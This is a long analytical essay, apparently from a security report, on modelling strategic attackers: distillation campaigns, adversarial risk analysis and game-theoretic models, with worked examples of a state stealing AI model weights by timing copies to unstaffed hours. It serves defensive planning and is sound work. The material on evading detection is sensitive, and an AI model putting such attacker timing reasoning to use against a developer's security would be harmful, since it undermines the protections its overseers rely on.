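### Switching routes automatically

A recent case from the AI industry shows how quickly an organised opponent can retry when each route takes few resources. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies say six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, sent millions of requests to American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

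The companies spread these requests over several routes, such as direct connections, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. When an American company tried to block one route, software automatically switched the requests to another. In an attack tree, the routes would be under an OR gate, and blocking one would barely delay the attacker.

This case is weak evidence about how fast an intelligence service could recover from losing a hidden foothold near stored model weights. It involved companies collecting answers from services that anyone can pay to use, not a state stealing weights, and a blocked account is much easier to replace than such a foothold.

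Shared causes of failure among an attacker's routes matter to the defender. Suppose an attacker has five routes and the defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each one in a given month. If the blocks are independent, the attacker has a 41% chance of keeping at least one route open. If a single sign of abuse lets the defenders block all five together, that chance falls to 10%. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, which should make the blocks less independent.

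They also suggest subtly changing the answers to suspicious requests, because an attacker who doesn't notice the change has no reason to switch routes. But the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures.

### What exposure costs the attacker

Retrying takes resources, and attackers can't do it indefinitely. Mandiant notes that attackers may never reuse malware written for a particular flaw once the flaw is public, because adapting it is often not worthwhile. By the time someone discovers such malware, the operation is typically over. UNC4841's response was striking partly because it departed from this pattern.

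Defenders can also learn from each attempt. Sophos placed monitoring software on devices that the attackers were using for research, which let it stop several attacks in advance and obtain custom exploits before the attackers could use them widely. European police seized a server that the attackers had used to deliver malware. Sophos has a commercial interest in describing its own success, but its account is still good evidence that attackers who persist can lose tools as well as time.

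Detection at one target can also make other targets harder to attack. After Barracuda patched its devices, UNC4841 could no longer exploit the flaw it had been using against any customer who installed the patch. An attacker with one valuable exploit and many possible victims may therefore avoid a well-monitored company, even if an attempt there would cost almost nothing.

Lenin's budget formula can describe this if n counts exploits instead of money. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and uses up one exploit, an attacker with three exploits has a 14% chance of succeeding, however long the campaign lasts. An attacker who starts with none and develops one a year can make five attempts in five years, which gives a 23% chance. The attacker would need a new exploit every three months to reach the 64% in the original calculation.

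## Whether probabilities can stand for an opponent's choices

Patching faster or resetting passwords on fixed dates can change when an attacker strikes, so a forecast from before the change can be wrong after it. The general argument against using timing models on strategic attackers goes like this:

1. A timing forecast can guide a decision only if its distribution stays valid once the defender has acted on it.
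2. A strategic attacker chooses when to act in view of the defence.
3. Acting on the forecast therefore changes what it forecast, so it cannot guide the decision.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so adding phases to a phase-type distribution does not address it. Reliability engineers can mostly ignore the problem, because ordering a spare pump does not affect when the old one will fail.

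### The dispute over terrorism risk

Much of the debate about this argument comes from work on bioterrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack from first decision to consequences. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, including branches that represented the terrorists' own choices, such as which target to attack. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

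One of the committee's criticisms was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like natural disasters. The committee wrote that, for problems this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input." An analyst should work out what the terrorists will probably do from what they want and what they can see of the defences.

The committee also believed that every assumption and parameter in the model would change after a first attack, so it recommended removing the part on repeated attacks. The same reasoning counts against a timing model that returns a detected attacker to an earlier state with unchanged rates.

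Some of the committee's members added a weaker argument. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) imagine experts using the DHS method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have multiplied a small probability of choosing the World Trade Center by a small probability of choosing planes, and judged the risk insignificant. But when there are thousands of possible plans, any specific one is improbable. A risk assessment adds up the risks from all of them, so a small probability for one plan does not mean that the total is too low.

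The difference between chance and choice also affects how a defender should allocate resources. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that a defender facing random events should concentrate resources where they reduce the damage most, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Suppose an AI developer has ten units of security budget for two data centres. An attack on the first would cost the developer $100 million, less $6 million for each unit spent there. An attack on the second would cost $80 million, less $4 million for each unit spent there. The table shows the average loss from one attack.

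| How the developer spends the budget | Attacker picks a site at random | Attacker picks the costlier site |
|---|---|---|
| All ten units on the first site | $60 million | $80 million |
| Six on the first, four on the second | $64 million | $64 million |

If past attacks were evenly divided between the sites, a 50% forecast for each would be reasonable, and the developer would spend everything on the first. An attacker who saw this would go to the second, so acting on the forecast would make it wrong, as the argument implies.

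### An attacker who does research

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a conventional analysis recommends the wrong defence. An attacker can carry out either plan A or plan B. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender has the resources to reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for each of them.

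The attacker cares only about succeeding. A conventional analysis therefore predicts plan B with certainty, and the defender spends the whole budget on B.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then uses it and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which works 30% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack through A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending lightly against both plans saves (0.6 + 0.12) × 800,000 = 576,000, so it is the better choice.

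The next table gives the average number of deaths. The last column is for an attacker who can test both plans, uses A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would.

| Defence | No research | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, plan A only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy, plan B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light, both plans | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

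Brown and Cox advise a defender who doesn't know what research the attacker can do to choose the defence with the least bad worst case. That is the light defence of both plans, which never leads to more than 144,000 deaths on average.

They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because the attacker then sometimes does nothing. This seems mistaken. The chance of an attack falls to 72%, but all those attacks succeed, whereas an attacker who does no research succeeds only 60% of the time.

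The example is a good argument for modelling what attackers can learn, but it doesn't show that acting on a forecast changes the forecast. This attacker ignores the defences, which reduce the number of deaths but not the chance of success. The conventional forecast was wrong from the start because it left out the research. A defender who knows about the research can add it to an event tree and get the right answer with ordinary probabilities.

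An example from Brown and Cox comes closer to the general argument. An attacker reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks, from most to least likely, and always picks the middle one, so the attack ranked most likely never happens. Keeping the ranking secret would prevent this, but secrecy is less dependable against a state, whose hackers may already be reading the security team's files.

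In another of their examples, the chance that an attack would succeed changes at random every day and is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An attacker who acts as soon as it reaches 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The target is the same in both cases, so an analyst who studies only the target can't work out how long the attacker will take or how likely the attack is to work.

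### Whether reliability concepts carry over

Computer scientists had raised similar doubts long before the terrorism dispute. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* whether reliability engineering concepts still work when someone causes the failure on purpose. They thought existing methods could model accidental security breaches fairly easily, but that deliberate breaches differed in several ways.

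A reliability forecast assumes a fixed operational profile, meaning a stable mix of the inputs a system will receive. Attackers abandon failed methods and sometimes invent ones that nobody had imagined. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security would never have a fixed profile.

They also noted that even an owner who understood the system completely would not know what the attacker will try, while the attacker knows what she will try but not what will work. The two can therefore assign different probabilities to the same breach without either making a mistake. Brown and Cox's example depends on such a difference in knowledge.

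Time was the hardest concept to carry over. Like the Chalmers researchers, Littlewood and colleagues preferred to measure the attacker's effort instead. To estimate the date of a breach from effort, an analyst needs to know how the chance of a breach grows with effort and how much effort the attacker will put in each month.

Suppose the work needed to steal a set of model weights is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 person-months. A state that assigns two people has a 33% chance of success within a year, while one that assigns ten has an 86% chance. The 60 person-months depend largely on the developer's defences, but the state can change the staffing whenever it likes. Premise 2 is therefore a much bigger problem for forecasting dates than for estimating effort.

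An estimate of effort may be unreliable too, because attackers learn and choose which methods to try first. Littlewood and colleagues also doubted that a breach becomes certain with unlimited effort, as the exponential formula implies.

Despite these problems, they wanted to measure security with probabilities, understood as degrees of belief. They suggested that an inventive attacker may look to the owner much like the "perverseness of nature", since both produce inputs the owner had not expected. This is a good reason to use probabilities for surprises. But unlike nature, an attacker can choose the next surprise by looking at what the owner has just repaired, so the comparison doesn't affect premise 2.

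### Probabilities as the defender's uncertainty

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) is the main defence of the DHS approach. Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Gerald Brown had served on the committee that criticised it, so people on both sides were defending their own work.

Ezell and colleagues argue that the probability of an attack describes what an analyst believes, given the available intelligence, and is not a property of the terrorist. A defender can be as uncertain about someone's free choice as about the weather, and can assign a probability to either.

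They also argue that avoiding numbers causes confusion. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other analysts what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

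Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot use knowledge they do not have. They add that if the attacker knows more than the defender, the attacker's choice may be "unmeasurable" in the mathematical sense, given the defender's information. That is true, but it means only that the defender's information does not determine what the attacker will do. The defender can still average over what the attacker might know, as Brown and Cox do when they give plan B a 60% chance and plan A 40%.

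Their stronger objection is that treating probability as a degree of belief lets an analyst state a number, but the number may be inaccurate. They cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that expert probabilities for political and military events are slightly less useful than random guesses.

### Conditional forecasts

Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They recommend estimating probabilities for the current defences and reassessing them when the defences change. For example, experts expected countermeasures on airliners to deter terrorists from attacking them with shoulder-fired missiles, so the probability of such an attack should fall once the countermeasures are installed.

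A reassessment after the change comes too late to help a defender choose. A company deciding between monthly and weekly patching needs a forecast for each policy in advance, and each forecast must include the attacker's likely reaction. The company can then choose either policy without making its forecast obsolete. Premise 1 is therefore true of a single fixed distribution, but a set of conditional distributions can satisfy it.

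The difficulty is finding the evidence for them. Brown and Cox give an invented set of records that shows why past attacks may not be enough:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

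Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because strong attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will defend against type A. If the new defences push the strong attackers towards type B, their success rate rises from 50% to 91%.

The bottom row is accurate for the old defences, and more records of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The defender needs to know who is attacking and why they choose one method over another.

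### Deriving the probability from the attacker's decision

The statisticians David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks developed adversarial risk analysis to produce such conditional probabilities. The method makes the attack probability an output, as the National Research Council committee wanted. Banks was also a member of that committee.

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to computer attacks. For each possible set of defences, the defender works out which attack would give the attacker the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes to the attacker.

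The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's values or beliefs, so *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies the method to malicious employees, gives those values and beliefs probability distributions too. A computer can draw one set of values and beliefs at random, find the attacker's best action, and repeat this thousands of times. The defender's probability for an action is the share of draws in which that action is best for the attacker.

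Suppose an attempt to steal a developer's weights would cost the attacker $10 million. It has a 50% chance of success under the current defences and would have a 20% chance under better ones. The developer thinks the weights' value to the attacker is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success times the value exceeds the cost, so the weights must be worth more than $20 million under the current defences and more than $50 million under the better ones.

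The better defences therefore reduce the chance of an attempt from 80% to 50%, and the chance of theft from 40% to 10%. A model that left out deterrence would keep the chance of an attempt at 80% and predict a 16% chance of theft.

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) analyses a similar choice. It finds that the best option is to install the defence, and predicts that the attacker will then probably not attack.

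This answers premise 1 in principle, but the result depends heavily on what the defender assumes about the attacker. If the weights could be worth up to $1 billion, the chance of an attempt is 98% under the current defences and 95% under the better ones. Deterrence almost disappears, and the chance of theft with the better defences is 19%. The developer must now guess how much a foreign government wants its model, rather than the probability of an attack. Intelligence analysts may find this easier to judge, since it concerns the government's aims.

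### What attackers notice

Premise 2 assumes that attackers see the defences and respond sensibly. In its reply to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) objected that some of the proposed models assumed terrorists know which early choices will lead to the worst consequences, when even the US government cannot always predict this with its own sophisticated models. DHS argued that such a model should use the consequences terrorists expect, which are even harder to find out than the actual ones.

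DHS also said that its intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. This is possible, as at least one committee member agreed. But unless the analysts write down how they assumed the terrorists would react, nobody else can work out how the probabilities should change under a new defence.

Ezell and colleagues add that it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a defence or changed their plans because of it. They suggest showing decision-makers both the original and the revised risk.

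A defender can also include this doubt in the forecast. In the earlier patching example, faster patching raises the chance that the attacker acts in the first period from 33% to 83% if the attacker notices the change. If the chance of noticing is 50%, the forecast should be 58%. The old forecast of 33% is less wrong when the attacker is less likely to notice, but it is right only if the attacker is certain not to.

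Large organisations also have habits that make fixed distributions more accurate. A team may work office hours, reuse familiar tools or wait months for a superior's approval, whatever the defender does. But a government can override these habits when a target becomes important enough.

Premise 2 is probably more accurate for capable states than for the terrorists in the original dispute. UNC4841 and the operators of BRICKSTORM, for example, adjusted their malware in response to defenders' actions. But a state can also miss a change, especially if it checks its hidden access only once or twice a year.

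### No probability, or an outdated one

Critics of probabilistic models may mean either that an opponent's free choice has no probability, or that a probability estimated before a decision no longer holds after it. The first claim is hard to defend. The National Research Council committee itself wrote that probability theory is suited to assessing bioterrorism and needs no replacement.

A defender's choice can also imply an unstated probability. Suppose the defender in Brown and Cox's example knows that the attacker can either test plan B or do no research. Defending only B then gives fewer deaths on average than defending both if the chance of testing is below 62.5%, and more if it is above. A defender who wants to minimise average deaths and defends only B is therefore acting as if the chance is below that threshold. A defender who plans for the worst case does not need to choose a single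 probability, but must still decide which cases are plausible enough to include.

Probabilities estimated under one defence are a poor guide to choosing another if the attacker is likely to notice the change and react strongly enough to change which defence is best. This is a serious objection to timing models with fixed distributions. It doesn't apply to models that estimate how the attacker would react to each defence, though those estimates may be wrong.

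It also doesn't apply to decisions that the attacker cannot see or does not care about. For example, a company can use a timing forecast to decide how much cash to set aside for a breach, because the attacker has little reason to react to that decision. The forecast may still be inaccurate, but using it this way does not make it less accurate.

There is little evidence that security models of any kind predict well. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed much of the work on measuring security from 1981 to 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". This does not show that the methods fail, and the survey is too old to cover adversarial risk analysis.

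*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objects that the hypothesis in Verendel's title is too broad. Nobody can represent health correctly with numbers, but doctors can measure many aspects of it, and a measure can be useful without being correct. Pekaric and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they tell users to ignore the absolute time to failure and watch how it changes.

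For strategic attackers, though, the changes may be less reliable than the absolute values, because changing the defence prompts the attacker to react. In the two data centres example, the 50% forecast gives the correct loss for the divided budget, $64 million. But it underestimates the loss from spending everything on the first site by $20 million, and so ranks the worse option first.

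## Models that let the attacker choose when to act

Adversarial risk analysis can predict how an attacker would respond to each possible defence when making a single decision, such as whether to attack. Markov decision processes and stochastic games extend this to a whole campaign, in which the attacker decides what to do next after every step.

### From chance to choice

In a Markov chain, chance determines every jump. A Markov decision process lets the attacker pick an action in each state, and chance determines only what the action leads to. For example, an attacker who has reached the weight store might choose between copying the weights now and waiting an hour. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The analyst computes the highest chance of success that any strategy can achieve, rather than the single chance that a Markov chain gives.

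To do this, software gives each state s a value V(s), which is the chance of success from there if the attacker chooses well from then on. A finished theft has a value of 1 and a failed one has a value of 0. For every other state,

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next.

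Suppose that a developer's security staff work 50 of the 168 hours in a week. They detect copying with probability 60% during those hours, and automatic alarms detect it with probability 10% during the other 118. An attacker who acts at a random hour escapes detection with probability

(50/168) × 0.4 + (118/168) × 0.9 = 75%

An attacker who chooses an unstaffed hour escapes with probability 90%. If better training raised detection in staffed hours from 60% to 90%, the chance of escape would fall to 66% for an attacker who acts at a random hour, but would stay at 90% for the one who chooses an unstaffed hour.

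If an attacker reaches the store while the staff are at work, copying at once is worth 0.4 and waiting until the staff go home is worth 0.9q, where q is the chance that the access lasts that long. Waiting is better if q is above 44%, and hidden access will usually last an afternoon.

In a stochastic game, the defender also makes choices. The calculation takes the highest value in states where the attacker moves and the lowest in states where the defender moves. If the defender uses a fixed staff rota that the attacker can see, the attacker still escapes 90% of the time. But if the defender staffs 50 random hours each week and keeps them secret, every hour is equally likely to be staffed, so the attacker's chance of escaping is 75% whichever hour they choose.

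*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) models the defender's decisions about when to respond to attacks and when to reset the system. Kreidl shows that fighting every attack in progress can be worse than allowing an occasional breach, even with perfect detectors. That may be useful advice, but it doesn't help with attackers who choose when to act.

### Attack-defence trees as games

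Attack-defence trees add the defender's countermeasures to an attack tree. *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios* (Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, 2016) turns such trees into stochastic games and divides an attack into phases. In each phase the defender moves first, and the attacker sees which defences the defender is trying before choosing what to do. The defender knows only which earlier phases succeeded.

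In their small example, an attacker tries to infect a computer by email, by USB stick or both. If the attacker uses email alone and the defender runs every available countermeasure, the attack succeeds 0.7% of the time. The attacker's best strategy is to use both, which raises the chance to 2.3%.

The main case study is a warehouse burglary. To remove electronic tags from the goods, the burglar has to enter the grounds, get into the building and deal with the security cameras. The game has 1,072 states, and a program called PRISM-games calculates that the burglar's highest chance of success is 41%.

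This answer can be calculated without a game, because the defences in the case study are free and the calculation ignores the burglar's costs, so each side does best by trying everything it can. The three phases then succeed with probabilities of 82%, 66% and 76%, which multiply to 41%. The game is more useful when costs matter. For example, Aslanyan and colleagues find that the burglar can have at least a 10% chance of success at an expected cost of no more than 150, where one attempt at the main gate costs 60.

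The phases have an order but no durations, so the model can't predict a date. The burglar also can't retry a failed action. Two other systems include both time and retries.

The first of these models, the attack-defence diagram, comes from *The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* (Hermanns, Krämer and colleagues, 2016). Attacker and defender can both act during the attack, and the attacker can gain skills and knowledge from earlier steps. Unlike ordinary attack-defence trees, the diagrams also allow repeated behaviour. An analyst translates the diagram into timed automata with random delays, and the program Modest estimates the cost and chance of success under different assumptions.

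The method produced such estimates for a cybersecurity case that Arcile and André describe as ad hoc. The case is therefore evidence that the calculation works, but not that its predictions are accurate.

The second system keeps the simpler tree and models the attacker's behaviour in a separate automaton. *Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata* (2016) introduced attacker profiles, under which the attacker chooses actions at random with given probabilities. *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) added costs that grow with time and a way to search for lower-cost profiles.

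The attacker in this model wants to swap an electronic tag in a shop, perhaps by threatening the staff or bribing someone. The attacker knows which steps have succeeded and how much of the budget remains, and can retry a failed step. In repeated simulations with the program UPPAAL SMC, the chance of success is 8% by time 10, 52% by time 50 and 95% by time 200. It is still 95% at time 400, possibly because some simulated attackers run out of money.

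Jensen and colleagues searched for a better attacker by giving each of eight actions a low or a high weight, which makes 256 combinations. Of these, 64 led to more expensive attacks, and they couldn't distinguish the other 192 from one another. In a separate test, strongly favouring threats and bribes cut the expected cost from about 229 to about 102.

So the choice of strategy matters a lot even in this small example. But the weights affect only which action the attacker takes next. The attacker starts each action as soon as the last one ends, and can be idle only by giving up.

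The defender chooses once, before the attack begins, which Jensen and colleagues consider more realistic than letting both sides act in turn. That may be realistic for a shop, but Barracuda and UNC4841 reacted to each other within days.

### Cut-the-Rope

Kouam and Rass extended Cut-the-Rope, a game in which an attacker already inside a network advances along a route towards a target while the defender checks one place at a time. A check on the right part of the route sends the attacker back to try again.

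The defender doesn't know where the attacker is, so Rass, König and colleagues (2023), in *Game-theoretic APT defense*, imagine a copy of the attacker at every possible location. The attacker chooses the route, and the defender chooses how often to check each location. Linear optimisation then finds the pattern of checks that minimises the attacker's best chance of reaching the target between one check and the next.

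In the original version, the defender checks at fixed intervals and the attacker takes a Poisson-distributed number of steps in between. Rass and colleagues add three patterns:

- The defender checks at exponentially distributed intervals, which gives the number of steps a geometric distribution.
- The defender checks at fixed intervals, and the attacker advances until an exploit fails.
- The defender checks at random intervals, and the attacker's speed depends on how hard the exploits on the route are.

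The pattern of checks can matter a lot. If the attacker averages two steps between checks, the chance of taking at least five steps is 5% in the original version and 13% when the checks come at random intervals.

None of the patterns lets the attacker choose when to move. Rass and colleagues write that the number of steps is "not a strategic choice". With fixed intervals, they assume that the attacker knows the defender's schedule, but the attacker doesn't use it. They note that an attacker could set its speed in response to the defence, but they leave this for a different game.

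They tested the method on attack graphs for two industrial robots. Optimised checks protected the targets better than checking every location equally often. For one robot, a modular arm, the best places to check were close to the target and barely changed whether the defender checked more or less often than the attacker moved.

This suggests that a model with the wrong attack speed can still identify good places to look, even though its estimate of the attacker's success will be wrong. But the test varied only the average speed, so it doesn't show that these would still be good places to look if the attacker waits for a check to pass.

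Later versions give the attacker better information but do not improve its timing. Kouam and Rass compare an attacker who knows exactly where the defender has put sensors with one who has only probabilistic beliefs about their locations and one who knows nothing about them, and the differences in information change only the attacker's route.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, use the game to guide AI agents that test systems for weaknesses. Language models build the attack graph from the agents' logs. These graphs matched 70–90% of the nodes in expert-drawn graphs and were 60 to 245 times faster to produce. In a trial of 44 runs, advice based on the game raised the agents' success rate from 20% to 43%.

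Attack graphs are slow to draw, so this removes an obstacle to using such models. But the attacker in the game still advances at random, by an average of two steps per inspection.

### Attackers who switch routes or wait

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) gives the attacker much more freedom. Each attempt to get past a security control takes a given time and has a given chance of success. After every attempt, the attacker can try the same control again or switch to any other within reach. Too many failures at one control lock the attacker out of it permanently.

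The attacker's payoff falls with the total time T of the attempts. A successful attack is worth

e^(−rT)

where r measures the attacker's impatience, and a failed attack is worth nothing. The defender has a fixed total delay to divide among the controls.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the network. Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker doesn't need to compare them all if the network consists of parts joined in series or in parallel. The attacker can instead compute one number, called an index, for each available control and always attempt the control with the highest index.

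In one of their examples, the attacker can either break a slow control, which takes 2.5 units of time and always works, or spend 1 unit on another control that opens up 20 quick ones. The attacker can try each quick control only once, which takes 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of success. With r equal to 1, the slow route is worth 0.08 to the attacker and the best strategy is worth 0.18.

An analyst who treated the 20 quick routes as separate attacks, each with its own first step, would wrongly expect the attacker to take the slow route. The analyst would then forecast no chance of success before time 2.5, but the actual chance of success by time 2 is 65%.

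This is probably the best of these models for an attacker who adapts to failure, but it leaves out patience. In the model, controls never get easier to defeat over time and delay always reduces the payoff, so the attacker has no reason to wait. The proof also assumes that the chance of defeating a control never rises after a failed attempt, which excludes attackers who learn from their mistakes.

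Optimal stopping games focus on when players act. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), the attacker decides in each period whether to start an intrusion, and later whether to end it. The defender has a limited number of defensive actions and decides when to use them.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) applies a similar game to advanced persistent threats. In each period, the attacker either compromises the system or waits, and the defender either recovers it or waits. The attacker can therefore stay quiet for as long as it is worthwhile, but the model describes the individual steps of an attack in far less detail than an attack tree does.

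### What the analyst has to know about the attacker

A model that lets the attacker choose requires more information than a Markov chain. Success probabilities are already hard to estimate, and Aslanyan and colleagues call finding realistic probabilities and costs "a research topic in itself". The analyst also needs the attacker's goals, costs, knowledge and planning horizon, any of which can change the answer in the staffed-hours example.

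An attacker ordered to deliver the weights by 5 p.m. has to copy them while the staff are at work, and escapes only 40% of the time. An attacker who can wait until evening escapes 90% of the time. One who doesn't know the staff's schedule may escape no more than 75% of the time.

An attacker who is detected may also lose other hidden access. Suppose that access is worth ten times as much as the weights. Copying at the best hour then has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, in units of the weights' value, so the attacker should not copy them. A model in which the attacker maximises only the chance of success would still predict a theft.

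Outsiders rarely know these inputs for an intelligence service. An analyst can try several plausible attackers or give each input a probability distribution, as adversarial risk analysis does. But if the plausible attackers behave very differently, the forecast will be wide, and more computing won't narrow it.

### All-seeing attackers

Defenders can deal with these unknowns by planning for the worst case. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) recommends that the defender assume the most harmful behaviour rather than guess where the attacker is. If the attacker's best strategy has only a 2% chance of success, a real attacker with the same options can't do better.

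A high worst-case figure is harder to interpret. In a standard Markov decision process or stochastic game, a strategy can depend on every detail of the current state, including details a real attacker couldn't see. If the state includes this week's secret rota, the software will find a strategy that uses it and report a 90% chance of escape for both the fixed and the random rota. A developer who relied on that result would conclude that random shifts don't help, although they would cut the chance to 75% against an attacker who can't see the rota.

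The pessimistic figure may be the right one for a state attacker, since a team that has been inside the network for months may well have read the rota. It is less reasonable to assume that the attacker knows facts that are not written down anywhere, such as which analyst will look at an alarm.

Partially observable models limit what each side can see. *DeepStage* (2026) uses one because a defender sees only logs and alerts, not the true state of the network. The defender has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025), the defender notices each of the attacker's probes only with some probability and updates the belief after each observation.

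Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of an intruder in the network, and that an active intruder would set off an alarm on 5% of days. If the developer is sure that any intruder would be active, 30 days without an alarm lower the chance to 2.3%. An idle intruder sets off no alarms, so the chance stays at 10% if the developer is sure that any intruder would be idle.

The defender's belief and the attacker's best strategy therefore depend on each other. The number of possible histories also grows very quickly. One yes-or-no alarm a day allows more than a billion possible records in a 30-day month. Exact solutions are usually feasible only for small examples.

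Modellers often simplify the problem by hiding information from only one player. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* hides it from the defender, so it again assumes an attacker who sees everything. Modellers can also train both players by trial and error, but the trained attacker may miss the best strategy, and the result would then understate the risk. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a defence optimised against a simplified attacker can be far from optimal.

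### Actions that nobody listed

Even the worst case covers only combinations of actions that the analyst has put in the model. The 41% in the warehouse study is the highest chance of success for a burglar limited to those actions, such as climbing the fence or using the gate, so it doesn't apply to someone who gets a job at the warehouse.

Rass and colleagues tested a version of this problem by letting the defender check only some of the locations, for example 75%, while the attacker could use all of them. The locations the defender couldn't check stood for unknown flaws. Both the optimised defence and the simple one did worse, by about the same amount. This is weak evidence that the ranking of the two defences holds when some flaws are unknown, but it doesn't help estimate the risk when nobody knows how many locations are missing.

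The analyst also has to include waiting among the attacker's possible actions. If a model's "optimal" attacker never waits, that may be because waiting was a worse choice or because the model didn't include it as an option.

### Which behaviours the models can represent

The table shows which of the four behaviours each model lets the attacker choose or repeat. "Partly" in the reserve column means the attacker can start with access or delay an intrusion, but can't save a foothold for a better time.

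| Model | Waiting | Access in reserve | Timing to routine | Retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aslanyan and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Hermanns and colleagues | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rass and colleagues | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Kouam and Rass | No | Partly | No | No |
| Tan and colleagues | No | No | No | Until locked out |
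| *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Attack-defence diagrams are marked "possibly" in the table because they have clocks, repetition and two active players, but an analyst would have to add the other three behaviours. FlipIt isn't in the table because it has no attack steps.

The gaps come from how researchers have built these models, not from the mathematics. A Markov decision process for the weight theft could track the attacker's position, the hour of the week and the current stakes, and could include waiting as an action. Axelrod and Iliev's die game is a small example. These additions make the model larger, since the hour of the week alone multiplies the number of states by 168.

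A Markov chain can also represent all four behaviours if the analyst already knows the attacker's strategy. Once a strategy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines what happens next, so the decision process becomes a Markov chain. The analyst can add separate states for an attacker who is waiting for the staff to go home, holding access until a crisis, or returning after an eviction. With the right probabilities, the chain gives the same forecast as the decision process.

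The chain and the decision process give different forecasts when the defence changes. Suppose the chain describes an attacker who copies the weights at a random hour when the staff are usually away, with a 90% chance of escape. The developer considers moving all 50 staffed hours to nights and weekends. In the chain, the attacker keeps to the old hours, 50 of which now have staff, so the forecast chance of escape falls to 69%. In the decision process, the attacker switches to weekday office hours, which are now unstaffed, and the chance stays at 90%.

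## What time-to-compromise figures do to security planning at AI developers

An AI developer that is improving its security needs to know how exposed it is in the meantime. If new defences will take 18 months to build, how likely is a foreign state to steal the model weights in that time? A time-to-compromise figure seems to give that probability. RAND's five security levels, which outsiders widely use to judge AI developers, don't include such a figure.

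### How RAND sets its security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND initially put the defence against each method in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted the levels through further rounds of consultation.

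A score is a rough estimate of how likely it is that a single operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with basic defences. It has no time limit. It also includes whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. A low score could therefore mean either that a state can't use the method or that it would rather not, and a state can change its mind much faster than it can gain an ability.

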